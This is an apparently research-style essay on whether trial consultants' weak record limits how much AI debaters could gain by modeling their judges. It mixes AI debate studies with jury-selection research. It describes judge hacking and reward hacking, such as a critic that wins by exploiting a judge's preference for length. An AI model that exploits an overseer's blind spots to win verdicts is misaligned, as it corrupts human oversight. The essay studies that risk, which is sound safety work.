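# Do the weak results of trial consultants limit what superhuman AI debaters could gain from modeling their judges?

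## AI debate, trial consultants and the argument that connects them

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. A debater could try to win more often through judge modeling, which means learning how a particular judge decides and arguing accordingly. For example, the debater might learn what evidence the judge trusts and what mistakes the judge tends to miss.

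Lawyers have tried something similar with jurors since 1971. They hire trial consultants to predict how jurors will lean, advise on which ones to remove, and test arguments before the trial. Researchers have generally reported modest effects, which may be because jurors are close to unpredictable or because the consultants had little information and crude tools. The first explanation suggests that AI debaters would also gain little from modeling their judges, while the second suggests that they could gain more.

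### How AI debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe the basic game, which is zero-sum. Both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides who won. Training uses the verdict to reinforce the kinds of statements that won. A system that plays many games against a copy of itself should become strong at debating, much as Go programs became strong at Go.

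Their example is a question about the best place for a vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could never compare every destination in the world, but can still settle a dispute about passports. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short web account of the same proposal, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

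The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly, and a judge can supervise debaters far more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical and list biased judges among the reasons to worry. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) rests its case for a system's safety on four claims, one of which is that good performance in the debate game implies a mostly honest system. Judge modeling could weaken that implication, since a debater that knows its judge's blind spots can be good at the game without being honest.

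In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments before human judges. The judges chose the correct statement 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no such gain. The experimenters recorded each judge's prior beliefs but didn't share them with the debaters, so the experiment tested debate without judge modeling.

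Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and used verdicts to train a model. One copy of the model solved mathematics problems, a second copy criticized the solutions, and a weaker AI model, which stayed unchanged throughout, judged whether each solution was right. When the solver trained without a critic, its score with the judge kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. But the critiques had to be limited to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length.

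Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to it by default unless designers restrict the players. Their critic didn't need an explicit model of the judge to learn judge hacking, only many verdicts from the same judge and a training process that rewarded whatever worked.

### What trial consultants do

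In an American jury trial, the court summons more people than it needs, and the judge questions them, often together with the lawyers. The judge dismisses those who are plainly biased or unqualified. Each side may then use peremptory challenges to remove a limited number of the rest without giving a reason. Lawyers can therefore reject jurors but cannot pick them. A consultant interviewed in *Why Jury Consultants Are Now Essential in High Stakes Trials* (Lat, 2024) prefers the term "jury deselection".

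Lawyers often have little time to learn about prospective jurors and can remove only a limited number without giving a reason. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Jury Selection Procedure* for one judge's criminal trials, 24 prospective jurors come forward, and counsel have ten minutes for questions, or 25 seconds per person. For the main jury, the defense has ten peremptory challenges and the government has six. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana lets attorneys see the jurors' written questionnaires one business day before the trial begins.

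Scientific jury selection, the use of surveys and statistics to decide which prospective jurors to remove, began with the trial of the Harrisburg Seven, a group of antiwar activists. Cleary's *Scientific Jury Selection* recounts that the sociologist Jay Schulman and several colleagues volunteered to help the defense, surveyed more than 1,000 residents of a conservative Pennsylvania city, and drew up a profile of the people most and least likely to sympathize with the defendants. The jury could not agree on most of the charges.

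A few years later, a team of social scientists worked for Joan Little, a young Black woman whom North Carolina tried for the murder of a white jailer. In *The Uses of Social Science in Trials with Political and Racial Overtones*, McConahay, Mullin and Frederick describe the team's statistical model, which cost about $35,000. The team surveyed a random sample of the county, used a computer program to group respondents with similar opinions about the case, and then found which traits best predicted those opinions in each group. These might be sex, income and religious attitudes for one group and the magazines a person read for another. The model estimated how willing a prospective juror would be to acquit before hearing any evidence.

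The team expected the model to be right 85 to 95 percent of the time. Its members also rated jurors' body language and deference to authority, and consulted a psychic. The jury acquitted Little in 78 minutes, but McConahay and colleagues credit the acquittal more to getting the trial moved to another county than to how they chose the jury.

Modern firms do more than help select jurors. According to Lat, a firm may survey thousands of eligible residents and then stage a mock trial lasting two to four days before 50 to 100 paid participants. The participants record their reactions on tablets as the lawyers present the case, then deliberate in small panels. The findings influence the themes of the case, which witnesses are called and how they are prepared, and how the opening and closing statements are worded. Fees range from tens of thousands of dollars into the millions. This work is closer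 to what an AI debater might do than removing jurors is, although a lawyer gives one speech to a whole jury and has to look for arguments that work on the group.

### The ceiling argument and the limited-means argument

The pessimistic reading of the consultants' record, the ceiling argument, has four premises:

1. Trial consultants are skilled, and clients pay them to win.
2. Their measured effects are modest.
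3. The cause is that individual people are hard to predict, whoever does the predicting.
4. AI debaters face judges of the same kind.

Therefore judge modeling will gain AI debaters little.

Premise 1 is true about consultants' pay but less certain about their skill. Cleary describes an unregulated trade whose methods have ranged from statistics to astrology, and one veteran told Lat that perhaps 20 or 30 percent of his approach is science. On premise 2, Diamond (1990), in *Scientific Jury Selection*, speaks of "modest success", while Lieberman (2011), in *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, judges the studies too flawed for a clear conclusion. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which infers a cause from a poor result. Consultants could do badly even with predictable jurors if they had too little time or the wrong model.

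Cleary comes close to making the middle step of the argument, citing an estimate that jury selection accounts for 5 to 15 percent of the variation in verdicts and inferring that consultants have little room to make a difference. This inference is reasonable for jury selection but does not extend to persuasion, because the other 85 to 95 percent includes the evidence, the attorneys' skill and the way they present the case. A debater's choice of arguments belongs in that larger share. Cleary also reports legal scholar Franklin Strier's suggestion that consultants may be most useful in helping attorneys present evidence.

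The limited-means argument accepts the modest results and denies premises 3 and 4. It holds that consultants do poorly because they have little data, use crude models and do little optimization, meaning they try few alternatives before settling on one, rather than because people are inherently hard to predict. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) describe the trade in a way that fits this account in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*. They write that juror questioning takes place under "severe informational constraints", with short questionnaires and quick judgments, and that consultants rely on experience where they could use standardized, validated models.

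According to the limited-means argument, AI debaters do not face the same kind of judge as trial consultants do, because the settings differ. A juror is a stranger who decides one case, while a judge in AI debate may decide thousands and leave a record of every verdict. The judge may also be an AI model that can be queried any number of times; in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge gave eight separate votes on every exchange. Even for human judges, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the verdicts, to save the humans' time. They meant it to stand in for the judge during training, but a debater with access to such a model could also rehearse against it.

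If premise 3 or premise 4 is false, the ceiling argument fails. In that case, the trial consultants' record would not rule out that AI debaters could gain from modeling their judges, but showing that they would gain, and how much, would require other evidence.

### Predicting, selecting and persuading

Both arguments are imprecise about how much one can do with knowledge of an individual, which covers three different quantities. Prediction accuracy is how often forecasts of a person's verdict are right. Selection gain is how much a side improves its chances by influencing who decides. Tailoring gain is how much a side improves its chances by giving each judge the argument most likely to persuade that judge, instead of giving all judges the single argument that works best overall.

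The last of these has an exact form. Let *p*(*j*, *a*) be the probability that judge *j* votes for the debater after hearing argument *a*. Then:

tailoring gain = average over *j* of [max over *a* of *p*(*j*, *a*)] − max over *a* of [average over *j* of *p*(*j*, *a*)]

The first term is the debater's win rate when each judge hears the argument that suits that judge best. The second is the win rate when all judges hear the one argument that does best on average. The difference is never negative, and it is zero whenever one argument is best for every judge.

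A debater can predict judges' verdicts accurately and still gain nothing by tailoring its arguments to them. Suppose that five of ten judges always vote for the more cautious of two answers and the other five always vote for the bolder one, whatever the debaters say. Anyone who knows these preferences can predict every verdict. A debater that could choose its judges would go from winning half its debates to winning all of them. But the tailoring gain is zero, because no argument changes any vote.

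A field experiment with more than 53,000 college students illustrates the difference between predicting what people will do and changing it. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzes the experiment, which tested reminders to renew financial aid. The reminders worked best on students whose predicted chance of filing was in the middle of the range. Targeting the students predicted to be least likely to file, a common practice in such campaigns, did very poorly.

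A simple model that fitted these data well assumes that a message shifts everyone's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of acting) by the same amount. A shift of 0.5 raises a person's probability of acting from 50 percent to about 62 percent, but from 5 percent only to about 8 percent. If arguments worked on judges this way, a debater could use a forecast of each judge's leaning to decide where to focus its effort. The forecast would not help it choose an argument, because the argument with the largest shift would be best for every judge, and the gain from tailoring would again be zero.

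Prediction can still help with persuasion, however. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) reviews evidence that forecasts of what people will do can be a workable proxy for whom a message will influence, sometimes a better one than direct estimates of influence. This tends to happen when the effects are small, and so hard to measure, and when people's likely behavior helps predict how they will respond. Researchers would need to measure whether judges' leanings help predict their response to particular arguments.

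Any limit on what debaters could gain from modeling their judges would have to be a limit on the tailoring gain, and consultants' poor results in choosing jurors are at best indirect evidence of one. Scientific jury selection depends on prediction accuracy and aims at selection gain, which is unavailable in the debate game as Irving and colleagues define it because the debaters have no say in who judges. Mock trials are closer to persuasion, but they mainly help a lawyer find the best single argument for a group, and the tailoring gain is only the improvement over that argument.

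A debater can also win more debates without the judge making more errors overall. Suppose a debater defends the right answer in 50 debates and the wrong answer in 50, and modeling the judge wins it four more debates in each group. The debater gains eight wins, but the judge makes four new errors and avoids four old ones, so the total number of errors stays the same. If all eight wins had come in debates where the debater was wrong, the judge would have made eight more errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 human judges in which slanted rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using it. That figure is an average over debates in which that side accused the real culprit of a detective story and debates in which it accused an innocent suspect. The debater benefits from every extra win,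 but only extra errors undermine the purpose of AI debate, and their number also depends on whether the opponent models the same judge.

How much could a debater gain by tailoring its arguments to its judge if it had long records of that judge and could test many arguments in advance? How much of that gain would turn into wrong verdicts? Do the modest results of trial consultants limit either the gain or the share of it that leads to wrong verdicts?

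## What studies of trial consultants have found

Premise 2 of the ceiling argument, that trial consultants have modest measured effects, holds up fairly well for choosing jurors. What lawyers can learn about jurors predicts their verdicts only weakly, and lawyers often remove the wrong people. But nearly all of the research is about choosing jurors. Researchers have rarely tested whether consultants help lawyers argue better, which is the part of their work closest to judge modeling.

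### How well jurors' traits predict their verdicts

Researchers often test scientific jury selection by asking people about themselves, giving them all the same case and checking how well their answers predict their verdicts. In an experiment published in 1980, 367 actual jurors answered questions about their backgrounds and attitudes and gave their preferred verdicts in four simulated trials. The trials were audiotapes of about 25 minutes each, with opening and closing statements, witnesses and a judge's instructions. Three were criminal (murder, rape and robbery) and the fourth was a lawsuit against a transport company over an accident. Regression, which finds the weighting of the answers that best predicts the verdicts, explained only 5 to 16 percent of the variance in verdict preferences, depending on the case.

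Explained variance is the share of the differences between jurors' verdicts that a forecast accounts for. It equals the square of the correlation between forecast and verdict, so 5 to 16 percent corresponds to correlations of about 0.22 to 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If jurors split evenly between the two sides and a consultant sorts them into two equal groups, likely supporters and likely opponents, a correlation of *r* means the consultant is right about a fraction (1 + *r*)/2 of them. The consultant would classify 61 percent of jurors correctly at the bottom of the range and 70 percent at the top, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

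A consultant in a real case would probably do worse. Regressions fitted to one group of people usually predict new people less accurately. Pretrial opinion surveys also go to people who have not heard the case, so the consultant has to predict an attitude and assume that the verdict follows from it.

Hepburn (1980), in *The Objective Reality of Evidence and the Utility of Systematic Jury Selection*, studied how attitudes relate to verdicts. Interviewers questioned 305 registered voters in St. Louis County, Missouri, and had them read a six-page summary based on a real murder trial. The defendant was a young Black man, the victim was a white police officer, and the defense argued that the police had falsified evidence. Nine background traits, including age, race, education and military service, together explained 8 percent of the variance in verdicts. Attitudes toward the police and toward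 punishment, each measured with four or five questions, predicted verdicts better. Each had a correlation of about 0.3 with the verdict, which implies that together they explained roughly 15 percent of the variance, close to the best result in the experiment with 367 jurors.

Hepburn also asked everyone to rate the strength of each side's evidence. With these ratings included, the model explained 54 percent of the variance, and the two attitudes contributed less than 2 percent of that. Jurors' attitudes may matter more than this figure suggests. Everyone had read the same six pages, so the evidence itself could not explain why some people voted guilty and others did not. People differed in how strong they found the evidence, and as Hepburn points out, their attitudes probably influenced that. They also gave the ratings after choosing a verdict, and some may have adjusted the ratings to match.

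Lawyers cannot ask prospective jurors to rate the evidence before the trial, so 15 percent is the relevant figure for a lawyer trying to predict a juror. An AI debater that had seen how a judge weighed evidence in earlier debates might be able to estimate how that judge would rate the evidence in a new one.

Other summaries give figures in the same range or lower. Giewat (2008), a trial consultant reviewing a book on scientific jury selection, writes that consultants might account for 1 to 10 percent of the variation. Oostinga and Willmott (2017) write in a fact sheet that demographic factors alone predict as little as 2 percent of trial verdicts. They presumably mean 2 percent of the variance, since a coin toss would correctly predict far more than 2 percent.

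The useful traits also change from case to case. According to Diamond, researchers had found no profile of a good juror for the defense, the plaintiff or the prosecution that worked across cases. Giewat recalls an employment discrimination suit in which devout Baptists had little sympathy for a plaintiff with a strong claim, because the plaintiff had been unfaithful in marriage. Religion was a valuable clue in that case but might not matter in the next one. Giewat adds that specific questions predict behavior better than general ones. Asking jurors how often large corporations cheat to get ahead is more useful than asking whether they dislike large corporations.

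*Juror Selection* (Horowitz, 1980) compared statistical and intuitive methods of choosing jurors. Forty-eight law students acted as defense lawyers after training in either systematic selection, which relies on measured relationships between traits and verdicts, or the conventional methods attorneys use, which rely on intuition. Each student worked on one of four criminal cases and questioned prospective jurors from a pool of 69 people taking evening courses. The jurors then heard an audiotape of the case and decided individually. Systematic selection predicted favorable jurors better in cases where traits and verdicts were strongly related, while conventional methods did better where the relationship was weak or absent. Overall, systematic selection had no advantage.

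There were only about six students for each combination of the two methods and four cases, and none was an experienced lawyer. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a statistical profile can only help if the traits in it matter to the case. Diamond wrote that nobody had yet found a way to predict in which cases they would.

### What happens when lawyers remove jurors

Jurors whom lawyers remove normally go home, so nobody learns how they would have voted. For *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (1978), Zeisel and Diamond studied 12 criminal trials at a federal court in Illinois. They asked jurors whom lawyers had removed by peremptory challenge to stay and watch, and 85 did. These shadow jurors voted by secret ballot at the end of the trial. Zeisel and Diamond combined their votes with those of the real jurors to estimate how the jury would have voted if the lawyers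 had removed no one. They converted the votes into a chance of conviction using earlier data from 225 trials on how juries' first ballots relate to their verdicts.

In seven of the trials, the removals changed the chance of conviction by 8 percentage points or less. In the other five, the removals lowered it by 13 to 72 points, and in two of those they probably turned a conviction into an acquittal. The average shift over all 12 trials was about 11 points toward acquittal, and more than half of it came from a single case.

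An average effect of 11 points would be substantial, but 12 trials are too few to establish it. These trials were also not typical, since the judges agreed with the jury in only half of them, compared with 69 percent in earlier research. Zeisel and Diamond also had to estimate some votes. In most of the trials, they knew how the real jury had split on its first ballot but not how each juror had voted. In two trials, they had to infer the split from the length of the deliberations.

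The shadow jurors also knew that their votes would not send anyone to prison, which may have made them readier to convict. A separate group of spectators, whom the lawyers had never questioned, voted to convict 80 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the real and removed jurors combined. If the removed jurors were affected in the same way, the experiment exaggerated how much their removal helped the defense. All five large shifts favored the defense, which is consistent with such a bias. Zeisel and Diamond doubted that the removed jurors were affected, because those jurors voted guilty only slightly more often than the real ones, at 66 percent against 61. Even without the bias, Zeisel and Diamond would have expected a larger gap, since the defense had removed more jurors than the prosecution and had generally chosen them better.

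Zeisel and Diamond also scored each side's lawyers from −100 for the worst possible removals to +100 for the best. Prosecutors averaged −0.5 and defense lawyers averaged +17, with individual scores ranging from −62 to +62. The high scores may not reflect skill, because a lawyer who removed a few people at random would also do well in some trials and badly in others. Researchers would have to follow the same lawyers through many trials to tell skill from luck.

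The trial judges questioned prospective jurors, mostly about their jobs, families, previous jury service and connections to the case. Zeisel and Diamond concluded that the answers did not tell the lawyers enough to identify prejudiced jurors. Their experiment measured lawyers' choices, so it shows how much room consultants had to improve on those choices, but not whether they could.

Lehmann and Smith (2013), in *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences*, used a larger dataset of real trials. It covered felony cases from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, Arizona, and included surveys of the jurors, judges and lawyers. Before deliberating, higher-income and more religious jurors leaned toward the prosecution while Black jurors leaned toward the defense, and the verdicts followed the same pattern.

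The strength of the evidence had a larger effect than the makeup of the jury. Lehmann and Smith found that an increase of one standard deviation in the strength of the evidence reduced acquittals by as much as replacing four Black jurors on a jury of 12 with jurors who were not Black, or raising every juror's income by about 40 percent. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average case and one stronger than five out of six cases. Lehmann and Smith call the effects of jury makeup small by comparison, but they are not negligible, since the incomes of two prospective jurors can easily differ by 40 percent.

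The lawyers in these trials understood only some of this. Before they knew the verdict, prosecutors were more satisfied with higher-income juries and defense lawyers less satisfied, as the results would suggest. But defense lawyers also strongly preferred juries with more women, even though women held some opinions that weakly favored the prosecution and the share of women was only weakly associated with verdicts. So the lawyers missed some of the information they could have drawn from jurors' visible traits, which fits the limited-means argument.

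### Why real trials can hide a consultant's skill

A skilled consultant may have little visible effect on verdicts because the other side has one too. If each side removes the jurors most hostile to it, the remaining jury may be close to the one they started with. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009) reports this kind of cancellation in 277 civil trials. Each side's removals were systematically related to jurors' race and ethnicity, but in opposite directions, so they had no overall effect on the makeup of the jury. Zeisel and Diamond likewise found their largest shifts in trials where one side had chosen much better than the other.

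Each side also has only a few removals, so even perfect forecasts could change only part of the jury. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers may not remove jurors solely because of race, and later rulings extended this to gender. Lehmann and Smith note that many people doubt how well these rulings work in practice. When lawyers do obey them, a consultant may find that race or gender predicts verdicts and still be unable to use it.

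Jurors then deliberate and reach a verdict as a group. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, of which 136 used mock juries and 70 used data from real ones. One of the most consistent findings in this research is that the side with a majority on the first ballot wins more than 90 percent of the time. Changing two or three votes therefore matters most when it changes which side has the majority. Four of the trials that Zeisel and Diamond studied illustrate this:

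| Charge | Guilty votes on first ballot, without removals | Guilty votes on first ballot, real jury | Chance of conviction, without removals | Chance of conviction, real jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing and selling stolen cars | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Preparing false tax forms | 72% | 92% | 89% | 97% |
| Buying a stolen television | 50% | 33% | 42% | 11% |
| Extortion and tax evasion by a politician | 67% | 33% | 84% | 12% |

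In the trial over false tax forms, the removals raised the guilty vote by 20 percentage points but the chance of conviction by only 8, because a conviction was already likely. In the television case, a smaller change in the vote lowered the chance of conviction by 30 points. Deliberation can therefore make the effect of skill on the verdict smaller than its effect on the vote when one side has a large majority, and larger when the jury is closely divided.

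Jury selection has even less effect when the evidence is strong. In the stolen-car case and one other, no more than two of the prospective jurors would have voted to acquit. According to Zeisel and Diamond, conviction would have remained about 95 percent likely even if the defense had made the best possible removals and the prosecution the worst. Giewat, writing from the consultant's side, argues that accounting for even 1 to 10 percent of the variation could be especially valuable in a close case. An average over all trials would hide a benefit that appeared only in close ones.

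These factors could give even a good consultant an unimpressive record, so such a record is not enough to tell a good consultant from a poor one. But they do not explain why forecasts were also weak in experiments that asked people for individual verdicts. Those jurors did not have to agree with one another, and no opposing side removed any of them, yet their traits and attitudes explained only a small part of the variance in their verdicts. The questions may have missed what mattered about each person, or verdicts may depend partly on chance, and the results fit both explanations.

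### The lack of research on persuasion

Researchers could directly test how consultants affect lawyers' arguments with a fairly simple experiment. They could give the same case to two groups of lawyers, let one group work with a consultant, and compare the verdicts each version gets from new mock jurors. None of the studies described above did this. To measure the tailoring gain, researchers would also have to compare the consultant's version with versions written for individual jurors.

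Research on juries in general shows that what jurors hear affects their verdicts. Devine and colleagues list strength of evidence, the defendant's criminal history, pretrial publicity and inadmissible evidence among the factors with consistent effects. They also list some juror traits, such as authoritarian attitudes and demographic similarity to the defendant. But a lawyer cannot choose how strong the evidence is or whether the defendant has a record, so we can learn little from such findings about how much a lawyer could gain by presenting the same facts differently.

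Hepburn suggested that lawyers could survey people before a trial, asking them to rate each piece of evidence, and then concentrate on the points that were hurting the case. Mock trials now do something similar. Hepburn did not test whether lawyers who followed this advice would win more often.

A 2025 doctoral dissertation evaluated a related method, surrogate juries, by comparing their findings with those of the real juries in 82 civil trials across 40 states. The surrogate jury agreed with the real one about liability in 88 percent of cases and came within 25 percent of the real jury's damages in 70 percent of cases. The reported odds ratio implies that the real juries found liability in about half the cases, so always predicting the more common outcome would have been right only slightly more than half the time.

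These results suggest that a stand-in audience can predict a jury's verdict well. An AI debater might similarly rehearse before a model of its judge. The results also show that juries can be much more predictable than the studies of individual traits might suggest. However, the surrogate jurors predicted a group's decision by reacting to the case themselves, and did not have to work out how a particular person would vote. The comparison also does not show whether lawyers who used the method won more often.

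Giewat believes consultants are most valuable in pretrial work, such as finding the weaknesses of a case and testing its themes, and writes that attorneys may get more "bang for their buck" from these services than from jury selection. Giewat offers this comparison as an opinion, and has worked on many cases but also sells these services.

Evidence is scarce partly because consultants do their research for paying clients and much of it stays private. A firm has little reason to publish a mock trial that led to useless advice, so the successes that become public may be unrepresentative. In *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science*, Heise and Heise (2026) discuss how transparent this research should be, especially mock-jury studies and surveys. They favor addressing the issue through private contracts and better training for the lawyers who buy the research.

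Researchers have studied jury selection much more than trial consultants' other work. Even so, Murthy and colleagues, who compared human and machine-learning predictions of jurors, write that few studies have rigorously tested whether consultants predict better than chance. The argument that consultants' weak results limit what AI debaters could gain from modeling their judges therefore relies mostly on thin evidence about choosing jurors.

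### Why lawyers keep paying

Lawyers' willingness to hire trial consultants might suggest that the consultants are effective. Cox (2026), in *Jury consulting booms in the Carolinas*, reports rising demand and interviews attorneys who say they would not go to trial without a consultant. They credit consultants with higher verdicts and leverage in settlement negotiations.

Lawyers cannot easily learn from experience whether a consultant made a difference, because they never see how the same trial would have ended without one. Lat tells of a lawyer who hired a consultant in 1984 for a case he thought was unwinnable. She reworked the case, he won, and he later became a consultant himself. Her changes may have won the case, but he may also have underestimated his chances to begin with.

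Individual lawyers try too few cases to tell from their own results whether consultants help. Suppose a consultant raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. A lawyer would need to compare nearly 400 trials with a consultant to nearly 400 similar trials without one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. Even then, the comparison could mislead if lawyers tended to hire consultants for their most difficult cases or their richest clients.

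Lawyers can also have good reasons to pay for a very small improvement. In a lawsuit over $20 million, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $200,000 on average, which is more than many consultants charge. A client may also want a mock trial to help decide whether to accept a settlement, and that forecast can be valuable even if the consultant doesn't change the verdict. Diamond found that scientific jury selection makes lawyers and their clients feel more confident, and they may be willing to pay for that too.

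## How predictable one person's verdict can be

Premise 3 of the ceiling argument is that consultants do poorly because individual people are hard for anyone to predict. Researchers could test this by having the same people judge the same case twice. If people often changed their verdicts, nobody could have predicted those verdicts well just from knowing the people. If they mostly repeated them, the verdicts would depend on something lasting about each person, and a forecaster who missed it would have the wrong information or the wrong model.

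Researchers have rarely retested jurors. But judges and survey respondents are usually much more consistent than they would be if the trial consultants' results were the limit of how predictable a person's judgments can be.

### The reliability ceiling

When many people judge the same case, some of their disagreement comes from general leanings, such as a tendency to convict in most cases. Some comes from stable reactions to a kind of case, since a person may be strict about violence but lenient about fraud. The rest comes from the occasion, including a person's mood, how well they slept and which testimony they missed. In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call these level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise.

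Someone who knew everything lasting about a person could predict the leaning and the stable reaction, but not the effect of the occasion. To see how much that leaves, let *p*(*j*) be the probability that person *j* votes to convict in this case, over all the occasions on which *j* might hear it. Let *m* be the average of *p*(*j*) over everyone. If a conviction counts as 1 and an acquittal as 0, the variance of the verdicts is *m*(1 − *m*), and it has two parts:

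*m*(1 − *m*) = variance of *p*(*j*) across people + average over *j* of *p*(*j*)(1 − *p*(*j*))

The variance of *p*(*j*) comes from leanings and stable reactions together, and the other term comes from the occasion. Reliability is the variance of *p*(*j*) divided by the total variance. The best possible forecast for each person is *p*(*j*), and its average squared error equals the term due to the occasion. So the largest share of the variance that any forecast can explain equals the reliability. Reliability is also the correlation between the verdicts the same people give on two independent occasions, so researchers can measure this limit without knowing how to predict anyone's verdict.

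Suppose a case divides jurors evenly and the reliability of their verdicts is 0.5. If the same jurors heard the case again with no memory of the first time, 75 percent of them would give the same verdict, compared with 50 percent if they had tossed coins. A perfect forecaster could explain half of the variance in verdicts, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between forecast and verdict.

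Even with reliability fixed at 0.5, the share of verdicts that forecaster would get right depends on how inconsistency is spread among the jurors. If every juror had an 85 percent chance of voting for the side they usually favored, the forecaster would be right 85 percent of the time. If half of the jurors never changed their minds and the other half decided at random, the forecaster would be right only 75 percent of the time.

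In the experiment with 367 jurors, their backgrounds and attitudes explained 5 to 16 percent of the variance in their verdicts. If the verdicts had a reliability of 0.5, those results would be between a tenth and about a third of what was possible. For 16 percent to be the ceiling, the reliability would have to be 0.16, and jurors who heard a case that splits jurors evenly a second time would repeat their verdicts only 58 percent of the time. For 5 percent to be the ceiling, they would repeat them less than 53 percent of the time. The ceiling argument therefore holds only if jurors are just slightly more consistent than chance, which would be 50 percent.

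Reliability limits forecasts that use only the person and the case, but a forecaster may also have information about the occasion. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) reports that a judge's mood, fatigue and even the weather have modest but detectable effects on sentences. An AI debater might not have this information, but it could more easily have a record of the cases the judge had just decided, which can also affect the verdict. In *Independence of Multiple Verdicts by Jurors and Juries* (Kerr, Harmon and Graves, 1982), mock jurors judged several cases in a row. Those who had first seen strong prosecution cases were less likely to convict in a moderate case than those who had first seen weak ones.

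### How consistently people judge the same case

The best-known figures on how much judges differ come from *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), a study that the book *Noise* draws on. In 1979, interviewers asked federal judges to sentence the same 16 imaginary offenders. The judges were given seven facts about each offender, including the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and criminal record, and the amount of money involved. According to a University of Chicago podcast about *Noise*, the judges agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three of the 16 cases.

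Among the 208 judges in the analysis, differences between the cases accounted for 45 percent of the variance in prison time, and differences in the judges' general severity accounted for 21 percent. The remaining 34 percent came mostly from judges disagreeing about what mattered in a case. For example, some were much harder on bank robbers than on people who committed fraud, while others treated the two groups more alike.

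Only differences between judges help predict which judge will give which sentence in a single case, so the 45 percent can be set aside, leaving 55 percentage points. Judges' general severity accounts for 21 of these. Clancy and colleagues traced another 22.8 points to judges' different reactions to six features of the cases, mainly the type of crime (11.7 points) and the offender's record (4.8 points). If these figures are taken at face value, general severity and stable reactions to case features explain 80 percent of the disagreement about a typical case.

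This is probably too high, because a judge who answers partly at random will seem to react to some features more than others. Apart from their average, the judge's 16 sentences can vary in 15 independent ways, and the six features account for six of these. The other nine together contain about 11 points. If those 11 points are all chance, and chance contributes equally to the average and to each of the 15 ways, it accounts for about 20 of the 55 points. By this rough estimate, the reliability would be about 0.64, still four times the level at which the ceiling argument would explain the best of the results with jurors.

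The true figure could be higher or lower. Each judge sentenced each offender only once, in an interview of about 90 minutes. A judge who was in a harsh mood that day would look like a harsh judge in general, and Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how a judge's sentences change over time. But Uhl, a doctoral student whose work the University of Cambridge describes, doubts that busy judges pay much attention to hypothetical cases. If they don't, researchers may mistake inattention for inconsistency, and judges may be more consistent in court than in surveys.

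A prison term also reveals more about a judge's views than a verdict does. When Clancy and colleagues looked only at whether judges would imprison the offender, general severity accounted for 10 percent of the variance and the interactions for 53 percent. Each judge's general severity therefore explained about 16 percent of the disagreement about a typical case. The rest was a mixture of stable reactions and chance, which they did not separate for this decision. Predicting much more of the disagreement would require knowing how each judge reacts to that kind of case.

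Jurors seem to be similar. In *Some Steps Between Attitudes and Verdicts* (2003), Ellsworth reports that researchers who looked for people inclined to convict in almost any case mostly failed to find them. Attitudes to the death penalty are one of the few exceptions, since people who support it are more likely to convict in a wide range of criminal cases. But these attitudes typically explain only about 4 percent of the variance in verdicts, and some evidence suggests that supporters are more likely to acquit in drunk-driving cases.

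Ellsworth points out that jurors who hear the same evidence usually disagree at first, so differences between them must matter, yet the traits researchers measure predict little. Chance may be part of the explanation. One juror might sleep badly and miss some testimony, and another might have an evening conversation that changes how they see the case. But some differences in attention would recur. Ellsworth expects a hunter to follow testimony about a bullet's path more closely than other jurors would, and a questionnaire about attitudes to crime would miss this.

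Researchers could separate stable tendencies from chance by following the same juror through many cases, but Ellsworth notes that they rarely have enough decisions by one juror. They do have enough for bail magistrates, who decide whether to release people awaiting trial. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied about 22,000 decisions by 21 magistrates in the Texas county that includes Houston. In each case, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, or set an amount of bail.

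Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate decided them the same way 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. If the decisions were split evenly, 76 percent agreement would correspond to a reliability of about 0.5, as in the example above. The magistrates also reacted distinctively to certain kinds of cases. The researchers modeled each magistrate's decisions, and the models of two of them disagreed in 94 percent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger.

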